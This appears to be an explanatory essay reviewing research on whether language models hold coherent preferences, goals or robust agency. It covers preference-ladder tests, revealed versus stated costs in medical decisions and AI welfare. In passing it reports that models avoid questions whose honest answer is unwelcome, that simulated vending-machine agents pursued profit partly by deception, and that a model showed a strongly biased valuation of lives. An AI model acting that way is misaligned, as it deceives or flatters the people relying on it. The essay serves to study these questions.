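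These results make it harder to dismiss the preferences as noise, but they don't show that the preferences belong to the model in the way a person's goals do. Larger models had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train them on much of the same text. A model might have learned which outcomes people usually describe as good and use that to rank outcomes when asked. The ranking would be coherent, but it might not affect anything else the model does.

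### Ladders of outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether these preferences extend to new outcomes. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. An example in their instructions goes from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times.

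If a model prefers a good generator to a kayak, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the kayak. The researchers counted a ladder as consistent against a given statement if the model chose each step at least as often as every lower one. Each model produced 3,000 of these results.

| Share of results with no reversal | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
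| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all 16 versions tested was 59.5%. The models picked the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which steps were better. A model has cyclic preferences if it prefers an excellent generator to a good one, the good one to a kayak, and the kayak to the excellent generator. The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than the mini version, so larger models were not reliably more coherent. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models most, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

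The average of 59.5% is less bad than it sounds, because a ladder has six steps up and one small reversal is enough to fail it. If each step independently had a 92% chance of avoiding a reversal, about 61% of ladders would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not be able to tell some neighbouring steps apart. They treat the low scores for religion and personal freedom as evidence that models reproduce real moral disagreements in their training text, but the religion category has only one ladder and the personal freedom category has only three.

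The measure can also be too generous. A model that always picked the first option would choose every step exactly half the time and get a perfect score. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 passed 80.1% of the time, but its choices showed a statistically significant trend along the ladder in only 58.0% of cases. At least 22% of its results therefore passed without a significant trend. That may be reasonable if the comparison statement was far better or worse than the whole ladder, but it is little evidence that the model's values extend to new cases. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.

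The two studies' results probably conflict less than their conclusions do. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot in value, so a model has little chance to contradict itself. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so reversals are likely. Large models seem to have a stable rough ranking that becomes unreliable when the differences are small. It is still disputed whether a rough ranking counts as a value system, and whether coherence still grows with capability when models compare outcomes that are closer in value. Andrews regards the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding as contested for this reason.

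### Choices with something at stake

A model can say which state of the world it prefers without having to act on that preference, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40, and then completed the version it chose. In others, it picked one of two questions to answer or one of two work assignments to begin.

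Models picked the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and the difference was larger in more capable models. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. By the study's estimate, models would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one without an unwelcome answer. This matters for an adviser, because the honest answer to "Can I afford to retire?" is often unwelcome. But the models were choosing between two questions, so the result does not show that they would avoid an awkward question if it were the only one.

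Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cyclic preferences, which supports Mazeika and colleagues' findings. Part of this trend arises because weaker models more often favour an option because it is listed first or second, which can create cycles.

| Correlation between capability and cycles | All models | Without strongly order-biased models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | −0.67 | −0.60 |
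| Work assignments | Not given in the main results | −0.25 (not statistically significant) |

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair for measuring how coherent the models are, but less helpful for judging whether capable models develop values, since a model can lose its bias towards the first option without coming to care about anything.

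The researchers define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. Preferences in this sense are well supported. Having a goal should involve more than such a disposition, because someone who wants an outcome will usually put effort into bringing it about, at least when effort helps.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would produce better work when it could bring about an outcome they preferred. They first fitted each model's utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry was judged the best.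 In one version, the outcome ranked high in the model's fitted utilities, and in the other it ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
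| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no different from chance. The models could do better work, since they did so when the prompt asked for more effort. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better work than a competition with no prize, and the result was the same in a version of the essay task with reasoning switched on.

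Someone who thinks the preferences are real could argue that the models did not believe in the sponsor. The models did respond to harmful outcomes, which suggests that they took some account of consequences, though that may just be a trained reaction to harmful content. A goal also need not affect how well one writes. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a favourite charity and a dull one, and shows a preference by choosing which job to take. Zhou and Ackerman accept that preferences might affect behaviour in settings they did not test, and they did not test the most advanced models. Still, their result shows that a coherent ranking does not establish a motive, since a ranking can predict 94% of a model's choices between outcomes without predicting how hard the model will work for them.

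### What models say they want

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used medical decisions to compare asking a model about its goals with inferring them. A model read a patient's details, gave the probability of an illness, and separately chose whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

The best decision depends on the loss from each mistake. Suppose the chance of illness is 20%, the loss from a false alarm is 1, and the loss from deferring is 0.5.

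| Decision | Expected cost if a missed illness costs 10 | Expected cost if a missed illness costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the illness | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Rule it out | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Defer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that defers acts as if missing an illness is very bad, and one that rules the illness out acts as if it is not. From enough decisions, the researchers could estimate the relative weights on outcomes that best explained a model's choices, which are its revealed preferences. They also asked each model what weights it would use, which gave its stated preferences.

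| Share of decisions that the costs explain | Stated costs | Revealed costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The researchers chose the revealed costs to fit these decisions, which gives them an advantage over the stated costs, but that does not account for how poorly the stated costs fit. The costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched only a quarter of the decisions, while picking one of the three actions at random would match a third. When stating costs, the models usually exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm.

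Adding the correct probability to the prompt made GPT-5 with high reasoning almost perfectly consistent, with 99.2% of its decisions fitting a single set of costs. However, these costs differed from the ones implied by its decisions without the probability. When given the probability, the models were more willing to commit to a diagnosis, as if the cost of deferring had risen. If a hospital tested the model in one format and used it in the other, the model would be coherent in both but would have a different attitude to risk in use than in testing.

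Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The costs revealed by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction but often stopped short or went too far. They moved the wrong way in some settings, including 12.5% of those for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. An owner who states a goal in the prompt should therefore check the model's decisions against it rather than rely on the model's own account of its goal.

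The researchers stress that their method describes behaviour, not the internal process that produces it. The method can still be useful without settling whether the model has goals, since someone running a clinic may only need a good description of what the model will do. The size of the shift in revealed costs after an instruction closely predicted how much the model's decisions improved (correlation 0.91).

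### Robust agency

Whether a system really has goals matters more when the question is what people owe it. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally for their own sake. One route is consciousness. The other is robust agency, the capacity to hold goals and pursue them flexibly across changing situations. A thermostat responds to its surroundings, but it does not meet this standard. Long and colleagues require particular mental states and processes behind the behaviour, and they describe three levels:

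- Intentional agency: the system has beliefs, desires and intentions that work together to turn what it perceives into action.
- Reflective agency: it can also form attitudes about those states, such as wanting to be rid of a desire.
- Rational agency: it can also judge whether its beliefs, desires and actions are justified, and adopt principles to act on.

Long and colleagues suggest that desires could matter morally because a being's life may go better when its desires are satisfied, even if it feels nothing. Many philosophers reject this and hold that only conscious beings can matter morally. Long and colleagues accept that basing moral status on agency is more controversial than basing it on consciousness, but they claim the idea is plausible enough to justify preparing for it.

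A coherence score is weak evidence for any of the three levels. It measures a pattern in a system's choices, but robust agency depends on what produces the pattern. The program that returns the larger of two numbers is perfectly coherent and has no desires. Inconsistent choices don't rule out agency either, since people have desires and plans and still make Allais's inconsistent pair of choices.

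Long and colleagues connect intentional agency with planning, memory and learning, and reflective agency with introspection and awareness of one's situation. Rational agency, in their account, involves all of these plus abstract reasoning about principles. They claim that finding more of these capacities makes robust agency more likely, but not that any one of them is necessary or sufficient. They cite Voyager, a 2023 system in which a language model played Minecraft by setting its own objectives, writing code to achieve them and keeping a library of skills for later use.

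Researchers could extend choice tests to look for some of this evidence. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a restaurant might seem to want low prices.

| Change to the situation | Evidence of a lasting goal |
|---|---|
| The usual cheap supplier closes | The agent looks for another without a prompt |
| The website lists options in a new order | Its purchases stay the same |
| A new conversation starts, with no record of the old one | It pursues the same aim |
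| A cheap purchase now would make later ones expensive | It gives up the immediate saving |
| Researchers alter the internal activity that seems to represent price | Its purchases change as the goal would predict |

Passing these tests would not show whose goal the agent is pursuing. The vending-machine agents pursued profit for a simulated year, some of them by deception, which is much better evidence of flexible goal pursuit than a perfect CCEI. But the prompt gave them that goal. An agent that drops an aim as soon as the prompt changes is following an instruction. Its owner may want exactly that, but such an aim is less like the lasting desires that Long and colleagues have in mind.

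Long and colleagues also warn against taking human agency as the only model. An AI system might remember nothing between conversations but still pursue an aim very persistently within each one. It is unclear whether such a system should count as one agent with a lasting goal or as many short-lived agents.

### Four ways to misread a score

The most likely mistake in business is to delegate too much. An owner might give a system a bank account because of its near-perfect consistency score, even though the test didn't measure whether it can estimate its own chances of success or notice a fraudulent supplier. A cautious owner would start with purchases small enough that they could afford to lose the money, and expand the system's powers as it does well at the actual job.

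A second mistake is to trust a coherent system that has bad aims. Coherence makes such a system more effective, since its actions conflict less often. If GPT-4o's ten-to-one trade between American and Japanese lives guided real decisions about aid, applying it consistently would do more harm than applying it occasionally. Mazeika and colleagues propose changing the model's utilities. In a trial, they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training set. Consistency tests cannot check a system's aims, because that requires a judgement about what the aims should be.

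People can also credit a simple rule with goals. A shopper who spends half the budget on each good passes GARP, and a tester who sees only the score might talk about what the shopper values. With AI systems, this mistake could lead people to give moral weight to something that has no interests. Long and colleagues warn that people tend both to see minds where there are none and to overlook minds that are there, and that with AI either error could do serious harm. It is therefore unclear which error a cautious policy should try harder to avoid.

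The last mistake is to conclude that a system has no goals because it failed a test. A model that reverses its preference between two similar generators may still pursue a larger aim reliably, just as someone who dithers over a menu can spend ten years building a company. The failure may also come from how the test was run. In Ajayi and colleagues' study, letting GPT-5.4 nano reason before answering more than doubled its score. A safety team that tested it only with reasoning off could have concluded that it had no stable preferences worth examining.
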